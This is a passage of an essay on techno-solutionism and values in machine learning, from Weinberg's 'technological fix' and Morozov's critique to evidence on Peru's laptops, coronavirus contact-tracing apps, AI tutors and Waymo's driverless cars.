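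Researchers can leave some of these choices to others, for example by reporting the error rates at every possible threshold and letting the school choose one. This is harder for choices already made in the data, such as how to label a pupil who disappears from the records, but researchers can state which rule they used and test whether a different one would change the result.

### The charge of relativism

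Haraway and Harding hold that all knowledge comes from some position, but both deny that every position is as good as any other. Haraway describes relativism as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", and therefore as another version of the god trick. She says she wanted a tool for contesting the claims of hostile science, and grew nervous when the most radical versions of the argument seemed to reduce all science to rhetoric and power. In her view, feminists need a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

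Harding accepts that people believe different things but rejects the claim that their beliefs are equally valid. For example, scientists once attributed women's exclusion from public life to their biology, and Harding thinks these theories were false, rather than true from men's perspective.

The denials are sincere, but Harding still claims that some starting points lead to less distorted accounts than others, so she needs a way to tell which accounts are less distorted. If she judges them by how well they fit the evidence, she is relying largely on ordinary scientific standards. Judging them by whether they come from a disadvantaged position would make her argument circular. The sensible reading is that positions help researchers find errors, which evidence then confirms.

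Longino is more open to the charge, because she allows that a theory may be justified for one community and not for another. She answers by distinguishing narrow justification, which requires a theory to survive criticism from within its own community, from broad justification, which also requires it to survive criticism from outside. She also thinks that several accounts of a complex process can be correct without fitting into a single theory, a form of pluralism that does not imply that every account is correct. For example, biologists who study how genes affect an organism's growth hold the environment constant, and so learn nothing about the environment's effects.

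Critics also rely on accurate measurement themselves, which counts against the charge that they reject objectivity. Someone who objects that false alarms affect 31% of one group and 12% of another needs those figures to be accurate. Birhane and colleagues counted papers, measured how closely their annotators agreed, and published the annotations so that others could check them.

### Motives and technical language

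Technical researchers sometimes complain, with some basis, that critics attribute motives to them and misunderstand their vocabulary. In machine learning, "generalization" usually means that a model does well on new data. Birhane and colleagues connect the word to a wish to reduce every situation to one common representation and build a single model for everyone. Yet one sentence they quote as an example of generalization says only that a model assigned higher probabilities to held-out documents than another model did. An author could write that and still believe, for example, that every school needs its own model.

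The critics have a good answer to objections about motives. Rudner said he was analysing what accepting a hypothesis involves, and that only research on scientists could show what they have in mind. A threshold implies a view of the relative harms even if the person who set it was thinking about something else. Birhane and colleagues also describe what papers contain. In rating how well a paper discussed its effects on society, they gave credit for any reasonably detailed discussion, whether or not they found it convincing. Their claims about power go further and depend more on interpretation.

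Andrews, who is also a critic of the field, makes a related complaint that philosophers writing about values in science have often confused two views. The reasoned view, which Andrews associates with the sociologist Max Weber, is that scientists should confine values to their proper place. The cruder view is that science can and should be entirely free of values. Few people have ever defended the cruder view, but Andrews says it has more influence on scientists and the public. Showing that a dropout threshold depends on values refutes the cruder view. Someone who holds the reasoned view could accept the result and ask that the school authority, not the programmer, choose the threshold.

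## What techno-solutionism means

Critics of techno-solutionism say that engineers and officials often settle on a technology first and then describe the problem in a way that suits it. For example, a school authority that debates where to set the threshold for a dropout warning has already decided to have a warning system, and critics are concerned with that earlier decision. Many writers use "techno-solutionism" as a synonym for "technological fix", an older term for using a technology to reduce a social problem with little change in people's behaviour or institutions. However, someone can choose a technological fix after examining a problem thoroughly, and the man who coined the older term was recommending the practice.

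### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, introduced the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea to an earlier figure, Howard Scott, who led a movement that wanted engineers to replace politicians. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling from the crowded outside platforms. Neither laws nor public education stopped people from riding there, but engineers solved the problem by building streetcars without platforms.

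*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) makes a general case for the idea. Weinberg wrote that social problems exist because many people behave in socially unacceptable ways. Solving such a problem by "social engineering" means persuading or forcing each of them to give up an immediate pleasure or profit for the long-term good of society, which is slow and may not work. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg therefore looked for technologies that would remove the need to change people's attitudes, or at least make the social problem easier to solve.

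His clearest example was contraception. The pill works only if a woman keeps taking it every day, whereas an intrauterine device requires a single decision. He also cited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's observation that making cars safer would reduce traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully. Other examples are harder to defend. Weinberg mentioned giving free air conditioners to Black families in Watts, a Los Angeles neighbourhood where riots had broken out the year before, on the theory that riots are related to hot weather. He called this idea "really fanciful", but Johnston reports that he also lobbied for slums to be air-conditioned.

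Weinberg admitted that technological fixes are often incomplete and tend to replace one social problem with another. He wrote that technology "will never replace social engineering", but could give social reformers more options and more time.

Some of his remarks come close to what later critics condemn. He thought a neat solution often helps people focus on a problem, and doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available. He also urged the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems, partly because they were its most readily available resource. In both cases the technology came before the problem. This is not always a mistake, since people often neglect a problem until they can do something about it.

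### Morozov's solutionism

The writer Evgeny Morozov made "solutionism" a common term of criticism with his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt in the magazine Policy Options, he describes a habit, especially common in Silicon Valley, of recasting complex social situations as neatly defined problems that a computer can solve. He quotes the design theorist Michael Dobbins, who complained that solutionism reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked".

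Morozov mainly disputes how solutionists define problems, which he says goes beyond the old complaint that quick fixes fail on complicated ones. Inefficiency and ambiguity can be useful, so a technology that eliminates them may work as intended and still leave people worse off. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) cites his example of sleep. Once people can buy sensors that monitor the light, noise and temperature in a bedroom, they may start to treat sleep as something to optimise.

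In the excerpt, Morozov uses education as his example. Start-ups were then offering online courses to hundreds of thousands of students, who marked each other's work. Such courses may deliver facts well, but Morozov thinks that universities exist to teach critical thinking, and that the average of a few students' marks cannot replace a teacher's detailed response. He feared that administrators would choose the courses because they were cheap, and that support for more demanding reforms would weaken.

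Morozov's argument depends on what education is for, and people disagree about that. A student who wants to learn bookkeeping may need little more than facts and exercises. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, add that what looks like a wrong diagnosis may be a creative proposal that challenges current thinking. Morozov's view is easier to defend as the procedural claim that people should argue about what the problem is before building something to solve it.

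### Neutral definitions

Sætra and Selinger object that "techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" have become insults, and they propose neutral definitions. They define a techno-fix as a technological remedy for a social problem, one that doesn't try to change social norms and makes little use of political power or economic incentives to change how individuals behave. Electric cars are an example, because they can reduce pollution while people go on driving as before.

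Sætra and Selinger describe solutionism as a way of thinking in which people are confident that they can use reason to overcome social problems, usually by changing social norms a good deal. Techno-solutionists expect technology to drive the change. Sætra and Selinger's examples include Cybersyn, a Chilean project of the early 1970s to manage the national economy with computers.

Separating a remedy from a way of thinking lets someone criticise how officials chose a technology without claiming that it doesn't work. But Sætra and Selinger, unlike Morozov, also include the amount of social change in their definition. By that definition, a planner who studied poverty for twenty years and then proposed running the economy by computer would be a techno-solutionist. A company that invented a problem to sell a gadget would not be, provided its customers otherwise lived as before. Morozov would call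 the company solutionist, but not the planner. Critics who call machine learning solutionist usually use the word in roughly Morozov's sense.

### Seat belts, vaccines and dropout warnings

Seat belts are a hard case for Sætra and Selinger's definition of a techno-fix. A belt protects people only if they fasten it on every journey, and many governments have used fines to make them do so. An airbag fits the definition better because passengers don't have to do anything. Vaccines resemble Weinberg's intrauterine device, since one or a few decisions can give years of protection. But a government that makes vaccination compulsory is no longer making minimal use of political power. The definition therefore applies to a whole policy rather than a device, because the same vaccine would be a techno-fix in a country where people accept it willingly but not in one that has to compel them.

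It is also unclear whether a vaccine addresses a social problem, since Weinberg's social problems arise from how people behave, whereas measles is caused by a virus. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) uses "fix" much more broadly, to include even eyeglasses. It argues that fixes are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that people are disappointed when they expect a technology to solve a problem of human behaviour. But if eyeglasses are a technological fix, so is almost any useful tool, and calling something a fix tells us little.

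Seat belts and measles vaccines are not solutionism in Morozov's sense, because people knew that car crashes and measles killed children well before these remedies existed.

The school example is less clear. A dropout warning only identifies pupils who may need help, and staff still have to provide it. Dropping out was also a recognised problem long before Wisconsin launched its system in 2012. But a warning system rests on the narrower assumption that pupils go without help because schools don't know who needs it. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about individual pupils added little to the predictions, which makes this assumption doubtful. They published this finding more than a decade after the launch, so it doesn't show that officials had failed to examine the problem. Whether they had depends on which alternatives they considered before choosing a warning system.

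### Five traps for designers

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* how well-meaning technical researchers can lose sight of a problem. Computer scientists learn early to practise abstraction, describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The paper describes five "traps" that result when researchers use this method to try to make machine learning fair. Its main example is a risk score that judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, but researchers who build systems to warn that a student may drop out can fall into the same traps.

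The framing trap is the mistake of modelling only part of the system that produces an outcome. Suppose a school uses a model that identifies 70% of the pupils who will drop out in each of two groups. If counsellors follow up 90% of the flags in one group and 50% in the other, 63% of the future dropouts in the first group get help but only 35% in the second, even though the model flags the same share of them in both. Judges create the same problem when they follow some risk scores and ignore others.

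Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a system in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the same learning method can sort loan applicants, defendants and pupils. Wisconsin's model used changes of school as a feature, but near an army base, where many families move for new postings, such a change may reveal little about whether a pupil is in trouble. Retraining the model on local records could correct for this, but it would not show that one district uses the model's flags to offer tutoring while another uses them to steer pupils out of difficult courses.

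A mathematical definition of fairness can also leave out much of what people mean by the word, a problem Selbst and colleagues call the formalism trap. A school cannot use mathematics to decide which of several conflicting error rates to equalise, and fairness also depends on procedure. For example, an employer may break the law by dismissing someone because of her race, even though dismissing her for another reason would be legal. A school could equalise its false alarm rate across groups and still treat a pupil unfairly by never letting her family challenge her flag.

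The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people respond to a new technology. In Wisconsin, suspensions count towards a pupil's risk score. If the state judged principals by how many high-risk pupils they had, some might stop recording suspensions, and the model would become less accurate. A technology can also change what people value. Selbst and colleagues note that punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, and that a score for dangerousness may lead courts to favour the one concerned with dangerousness. A score for on-time graduation could likewise draw attention away from how much pupils learn.

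In the solutionism trap, designers never consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. If they start with a model and gradually take more of its surroundings into account, they have already assumed that they should build it. Wisconsin, for example, could have sent more money or counsellors to the five schools that accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, without scoring any pupils.

Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate at all. In the courts, that would mean comparing a risk score with simply releasing people charged with nonviolent offences.

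This advice is sensible, but most of the traps are not unique to technology. A counselling programme can fail when a school copies it from elsewhere, or lead teachers to expect less of the pupils who take part. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element, such as how staff will respond, in the description of the system, but acknowledge that designers cannot plan for everything. Every real system will therefore fall into some of the traps to some degree. Finding one is a reason to investigate further, but does not establish that the system should not have been built.

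### In defence of solutions

Weinberg would reply to such critics that their alternatives also have to work. A family that needs help this year cannot wait for society to become fairer. Hight and Norbisrath, though wary of relying on drugs alone, describe a medical case that supports him. Ketogenic diets, which are high in fat and very low in carbohydrates, can reduce seizures in children whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Yet 40% to 50% of children stopped the diet within six months because it was too difficult or did not help enough. A remedy that requires people to change their daily habits can fail even if it would work for those who kept it up.

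The same reasoning applies to schools. Improving the worst schools in a state might do more than any warning system, but it could take decades, and an eighth grader is due to graduate in about four years. This difference in timing is a good reason not to dismiss a warning system for leaving the causes of dropout alone, but a weaker reason to think the system will help. Weinberg preferred fixes because they avoid the need to change behaviour, as an airbag does, but a dropout flag can help only if a teacher or counsellor behaves differently.

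The American writer Jason Crawford uses the critics' word as a compliment in *Why I'm a proud solutionist* (2021). He thinks optimists tend to play down the problems of technology, while pessimists are reluctant to believe in solutions. *My piece for MIT Tech Review on “solutionism” vs. complacency or defeatism*, a post on his blog The Roots of Progress, quotes his conclusion that people should be "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists".

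Crawford's example is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that Britain could run out of food. The population was growing faster than the farmland, and the natural deposits that supplied nitrogen fertiliser were running low. Crookes supported his warning with figures on wheat and land from every major European country. Within fifteen years, German chemists were making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air on an industrial scale.

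This is a good defence of trying to solve problems, but it doesn't answer Morozov. Crookes studied the food supply in detail before he looked for a remedy, and Morozov accuses solutionists of skipping that step. Crawford uses "solutionism" to mean taking problems seriously and believing that people can overcome them. Morozov could agree with much of that, since he says many of the problems solutionists work on are important and need immediate action.

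### Claims that nobody has to defend

Most machine learning researchers do not run schools or courts, but they can still promise social benefits in their papers. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, look for solutionism in these promises. They use the term "social claim" for a statement that a method could benefit society or be useful in practice. For example, a paper might describe face recognition as convenient when its only evidence is a benchmark score. They contrast such language with the experience of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

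Authors have to defend a model's score to reviewers, but often nobody asks them to defend the claim that the model could benefit society. Later authors can then cite that claim as though it were established. For example, a paper that says a new classifier could help schools reduce dropout assumes that schools lack good predictions. Authors who never have to support that assumption have little reason to examine it.

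Kou and colleagues answer several excuses for leaving things as they are. One is that machine learning researchers have no training in social questions. They reply that researchers can do something to support their claims without becoming social scientists. Another is that experienced readers know to ignore such claims, to which they reply that other people read the papers too. A third is that nobody can trace a harm back to a sentence in a paper. They reply that such a link can be discovered, even if people may not know of it yet.

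They also reject the suggestion that authors delete their social claims. They argue that funders and readers would still assume the work was useful, because the field rewards usefulness. This is their least convincing reply. Deleting an unsupported claim would not remove every false impression, but it would stop later papers from citing the claim. The argument also makes the charge hard to disprove, because a paper can be faulted for a social claim it does not contain.

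They attribute the lack of scrutiny to "computational capture", in which computational goals push social and practical ones aside. They cite a group of computer networking researchers who tried to depart from the usual technical idea of innovation. Reviewers repeatedly rejected the group's papers as irrelevant or trivial, and the group eventually compromised on how it presented the work's effects on society. Kou and colleagues propose that authors state each social claim explicitly and show which evidence supports it, perhaps in a diagram. For a dropout model, this might include evidence that schools act on the flags and that pupils benefit.

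Kou and colleagues support their argument with examples but do not measure how common such claims are. Birhane and colleagues' count gives some indication, since most of the influential papers they read mentioned no societal need and so framed no social problem. The charge of solutionism best fits the 17% that mentioned a societal need without explaining how the research was connected to it. It hardly applies to a paper about training a network faster, although someone else may later use the method in a solutionist way.

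### A word for failures

Sætra and Selinger observe that many people use "techno-fix" only for technologies that they expect to fail or that already have. Some critics even say that fixes can never bring more than temporary relief. Similarly, if people apply the word "solutionism" only after a failure, then solutionism leads to failure by definition. To find out whether it does in fact, researchers need a way to identify solutionism before they know how a technology turned out.

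Siffels and Sharon look for techno-solutionism by following the stated problem over time to see whether it changes to suit the technology. They applied this method to the Coronamelder, a Dutch phone app that warned people who had been near someone infected with the coronavirus. When the government announced the plan in April 2020, the stated problem was that health workers were overwhelmed by contact tracing, and the app was supposed to support them. Later that month, officials added that manual tracing was slow and missed some contacts. By the app's release in October, they no longer mentioned the overwhelmed workers when discussing the app. The planned solution was a contact-tracing app throughout. Siffels and Sharon call the abandoned problem an "orphan problem".

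An observer could have noticed this change in October 2020, before anyone knew how well the app worked. But a change in the stated problem does not prove that people reasoned badly. Doctors now reasonably treat obesity with drugs developed for diabetes, because obesity was already a recognised problem and researchers tested the drugs on it in new trials. Siffels and Sharon accept that people always have to construct definitions of problems. They object that officials redefined the problem the Coronamelder was meant to solve without carefully discussing it or comparing other solutions. A critic who suspects solutionism should therefore look for evidence of that discussion.

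### Criti-hype

Critics can also accept companies' exaggerated claims about their products and object only to the consequences. Kou and colleagues adopt the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, for criticism that concentrates on the harms of systems that work too well and overlooks how often real systems fail at basic tasks.

This objection applies to Morozov's argument that cost-conscious administrators would prefer online courses, which assumes that the courses could produce graduates cheaply. It also applies to anyone who says that a dropout score determines a pupil's future, because a score that staff ignore wastes money but is unlikely to ruin anyone's life. In Montana, many schools did not use data in their interventions, and in Wisconsin the high-risk label may have had no effect on graduation.

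Assuming that the technology never works would be just as careless. The Fields medallists who object to AI companies' use of famous problems accept that language models can solve these problems, so their complaint is not criti-hype. Both the critics and the makers of a particular system need evidence about what it does.

### Positivism without solutionism, and the reverse

Critics often make the charges of positivism and solutionism together. Johnston, for example, says that relying on fixes reflects a "confidence in positivism", by which he means giving priority to numerical evidence. Neither implies the other, but they may well occur together in practice, because a problem stated in numbers is easier to hand to an engineer.

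Perdomo and colleagues' evaluation of Wisconsin's system is positivist in that it relies mainly on measurement, but they used their measurements to question whether the state needed individual risk scores at all. Their work is close to the opposite of solutionism, and it is persuasive largely because they measured carefully.

A person can also be a solutionist without being a positivist. A designer might spend a year talking to pupils about what school means to them, learn that many feel nobody listens to them, and build an app on which they can record their feelings. Her methods are interpretive, and her account of the pupils may be excellent, but she is still a solutionist if she intended to build an app from the start and never asked whether the pupils would rather have smaller classes.

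The Coronamelder app may be a real example of techno-solutionism. In early April 2020, the stated aim was for 60% of people to use it. By the end of the month, the position was that the country should start using it "and then see what the effectiveness is". This could be a sensible plan to learn by experiment, or it could mean that officials had committed themselves to the app and were no longer using a numerical target to decide whether it was worth having.

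Positivism and techno-solutionism need different remedies. Teaching machine learning researchers to conduct interviews might correct an excessive reliance on measurement, but it would not by itself make them less solutionist. They could interview pupils and use the answers to improve a school's warning system without asking whether the school should have one.

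## How technical remedies for social problems have fared

Critics of techno-solutionism can list many technologies that disappointed people, and its defenders can list many that worked. Neither list shows whether techno-solutionism leads to failure, because whoever chose the examples already knew how they had turned out. A test for predicting success before the outcome is known would be fairer to both sides.

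### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed such a test in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, a 2008 *Nature* article. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they contrasted vaccination with the teaching of reading, both of which researchers have studied extensively. Vaccines have greatly reduced disease, but no method of teaching children to read has won wide and lasting acceptance.

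The first rule is that the technology must itself cause most of the improvement. A vaccine does nearly everything needed to prevent a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. A reading method works only through a teacher, so a school trying to repeat another's success may need new training, incentives and organisation, and each of these can go wrong.

The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, insurers and schools disagree about many things, but they can cooperate on vaccination if they all see that fewer children fall ill.

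The third rule is that research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves an existing standardised technical core. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since. Reading researchers have no comparable starting point and are still trying to find out how children learn.

Sarewitz and Nelson, writing for research funders, thought that programmes that break the rules may still be worth funding, as long as nobody promises quick results. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) similarly treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing between them. A technology that fails the test could still do some good.

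The rules are also vague enough that someone who knows a technology failed can easily decide that it didn't "largely" contain the cause of improvement. Predictions made before the results are known are therefore better evidence. Pielke made one in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, which applied the rules as the first coronavirus vaccines were reaching the public. He thought vaccines and eyeglasses passed, but had doubts about self-driving cars and artificial intelligence, because it was unclear what problem they solved or whether they worked as expected, and people had no experience with them.

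### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child, a non-profit that Nicholas Negroponte of MIT launched in 2005, aimed to give children in poor countries cheap, sturdy computers of their own. Peru became one of its largest customers and ran a randomised trial, in which chance decided which rural primary schools got the laptops first.

Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 318 schools after 15 months. In the schools with the programme, the number of computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18. Pupils used computers much more at school and at home, but did no better in mathematics or language. Some signs of better general cognitive skills were inconclusive.

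Fifteen months may be too short for a new tool to change how a school teaches. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore used ten years of administrative records from 531 schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance and some evidence that pupils progressed through the grades more slowly. Pupils who had received laptops became better at using computers, but they were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university. Teachers had received some training, but it did not improve their digital skills, and they made little use of the laptops in class.

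One could have predicted this from the rules. A laptop doesn't teach fractions unless somebody chooses suitable material and gets the child to work through it, so it fails the first rule. It also fails the third, which here requires a standardised core for teaching, because the laptop has a standardised core only as a computer. The second rule is harder to apply because the verdict depends on the goal. Someone who wanted children to learn to use computers could call the programme a success.

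Computers have helped pupils elsewhere, so the trial does not show that they are useless in schools. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, from the Cato Institute, notes that gains in other developing countries often came from structured programmes, such as after-school sessions with extra teaching time and guided learning. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal report large improvements in India from Khan Academy's online lessons when schools had help running the sessions.

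### Contact-tracing apps

England and Wales launched their coronavirus app in September 2020, and many critics called such apps solutionist. Phones with the app exchanged anonymous Bluetooth signals when they were near each other. If a user reported a positive test and agreed to contact tracing, the system alerted phones that had been close enough to the user's phone for long enough.

The app had poor prospects under the three rules. It could find and alert people, but it could reduce infections only if they then stayed away from others. Nobody can directly observe an infection that did not happen, so the app's benefits were bound to be disputed. It also ran on a system from Google and Apple that was only a few months old.

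Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, nevertheless estimate that contact tracing by the app prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Some of them worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app. They calculated the cases prevented on each day as a product of five numbers:

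cases prevented = N × p × t × r × c

Here *N* is the number of people alerted, and *p* is the share of them who were infected. For those infected, *t* is the share of their infectious period that fell after the alert but before they had another reason to suspect infection, such as symptoms, and *r* is the share of risky contacts they avoided during that time. Finally, *c* is the number of cases in the chain of infection that each infected person would otherwise have started.

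The app's records supplied *N*, about 7 million over the year, and a cautious estimate of *p*. The other three factors were much less certain. Kendall and colleagues assumed that people cut their risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant and by 40% afterwards. Varying only this assumption within plausible limits gives estimates of 450,000 to 1.4 million cases and 4,600 to 13,000 deaths prevented.

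The length of the chains also matters a great deal. If, for illustration, 6% of the people alerted were infected, half of their infectious period remained, and they avoided half of their risky contacts, 7 million alerts would prevent 105,000 chains. To reach a million cases, each chain would have to average nearly ten. Most of the benefit therefore lies in infections several steps removed from anyone who received an alert.

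Better evidence that the app worked comes from an unplanned test on 29 October 2020, when its developers changed the settings, after which the number of alerts per reported case rose 2.9-fold. An earlier study of the app's first three months estimated that its preventive effect then rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, as one would expect if the alerts were preventing infections. Over those three months, the app reduced cases by an estimated 13% according to a model like the one above, and by 24% according to a comparison of areas with high and low app use, though such areas may have differed in other ways.

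The app also caused harm that the estimate leaves out. In late 2020, only 5% to 7% of the people it alerted went on to report a positive test. Even allowing for unreported infections, most of those who stayed at home probably did so unnecessarily. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes users' complaints about incorrect alerts, which could lead them to isolate for ten days and lose some of their income.

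Apps did much less in some other countries. Three weeks after France launched StopCovid, the minister responsible reported that 1.9 million people had downloaded it but that it had alerted only 14. Australia's COVIDSafe was little better. *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, 2022) covers six months in which the state recorded 619 cases and more than 25,000 close contacts. The app found 17 contacts that human tracers had missed.

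Part of the difference was technical. Neither the French nor the Australian app used the system from Google and Apple, and both had trouble detecting other phones reliably. The number of infections also mattered, since New South Wales had so few cases that human tracers could follow nearly all of them. In England, tracers reached fewer contacts per case when infections surged, while the app could send any number of alerts. The app also had about 13.5 million active users by the end of 2020, or 29% of people aged 16 and over.

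### AI tutors

An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to coach students, usually with hints and questions instead of answers. Four trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. Their effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Google's tutor with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use the tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

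Google was evaluating its own product, but the outside firm it hired to set and score the tests did not know which pupils had used the tutor. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so pair work and careful planning may have contributed to the gain along with the chatbot. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults, and few school systems could provide one in every school.

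*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the gain from eight weeks with the tutor as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Dividing the gain in standard deviations by those figures gives only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations for a typical year. The gain therefore looks so large as much because pupils in poor countries usually advance slowly as because of the tutor.

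The Tennessee trial ran longer and produced smaller gains. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Within each school, they randomly assigned one or two grades to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

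Nearly all of the pupils tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

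In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026) report a trial in classes taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, attribute such results to tools that other people designed for instructors. In their trial, instructors designed their own tools, such as a coach that asked for a student's reasoning before helping, or a simulated client for students to question. The trial involved 7,200 students and randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or after a term. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations at the student level and 0.26 at the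 class level.

| Trial | Who directed the use | Measure | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Teachers planned and led each lesson | Independent mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Pupils decided when to ask for help, in supervised sessions | District mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues, one US university | Instructors used a centrally designed tool | Final grades | −0.37 |
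| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Instructors designed their own tools | Exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The pattern suggests that tutors help most when teachers direct their use, but no trial used random assignment to compare the same tutor with and without a teacher's direction. The trials also differed in the students' age, the subject, the length of use and what the comparison classes used. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other mathematics software in the comparison classes, which made it harder for Khanmigo to show a benefit. The instructors in the 19-university trial had volunteered and knew which of their classes had the new tools, which may have affected how they taught.

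Making students use a tutor may not be enough either. Oreopoulos and Low describe a small companion experiment in which some students had to consult the tutor after a mistake. The tutor's help made them more likely to get the next question right, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on what is measured. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial with 153 students learning to write proofs. Those who got a chatbot earlier scored 2.6 points higher on homework, but their scores on the next exam, which they took without it, were if anything slightly lower. A university that looked only at homework would have concluded that the chatbot helped students learn.

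All of this fits the rules fairly well. A tutor can generate good hints, but the student has to think about them, so the tutor does not contain most of what causes learning. Results vary with the teacher and the school, as Sarewitz and Nelson would expect. The rules gave less reason to expect gains as large as those in Sierra Leone within three years of the first such tutors.

### Driverless cars

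A driverless car is more like an airbag than a tutor, because passengers don't have to change their habits to be safer. Waymo, the largest American operator, gives more than half a million rides a week. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

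This is the company's own comparison, and it depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so it needs an estimate of how often people crash on the same kinds of road. People also fail to report many minor crashes to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless analysts correct for it. An advantage as large as 82% could be real even if the comparison has sizeable errors. The comparison is less informative about deaths, because Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

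A low average can also hide unusual failures. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

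Human drivers also enter closed roads, but they make that mistake independently, while cars that run the same software may all make it. A single software correction may also fix the problem in every car. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on a few incidents even when the overall crash rate is low.

### Where the rules went wrong

Pielke's doubts about self-driving cars have not held up well, at least for injuries on city streets. The cars now handle most crash avoidance themselves, and anyone can understand a count of injuries. But Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule, which calls for a standardised core, was hard to apply in advance. Cars had such a core, but automated driving did not until companies had spent years developing one. A funder who followed the rule strictly in 2008 might have rejected the research that later allowed the technology to satisfy it.

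A remedy that passes the rules may also solve only a small part of the problem. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so all of Waymo's miles up to June 2026 amount to less than 0.01% of one year's driving. Even if the cars are far safer, they may have prevented only a tiny share of the country's injuries. They don't address other objections to cars, such as congestion.

The English app is a more serious problem for the rules. It failed all three to some degree, yet it probably prevented thousands of deaths. Its 13% to 24% reduction in cases was not decisive, and vaccines did much more, but a health official in 2020 had no vaccine to offer and needed to know whether the app was worth having. The rules are better at identifying technologies that will work almost anywhere than at ruling out those that will help under the right conditions.

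### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, argues in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology mainly amplifies the intentions and abilities that people and institutions already have. Computers can help a school with good teachers teach better, but they will do little for one whose teachers are absent or overworked. By this account, giving everyone the same technology tends to widen existing gaps.

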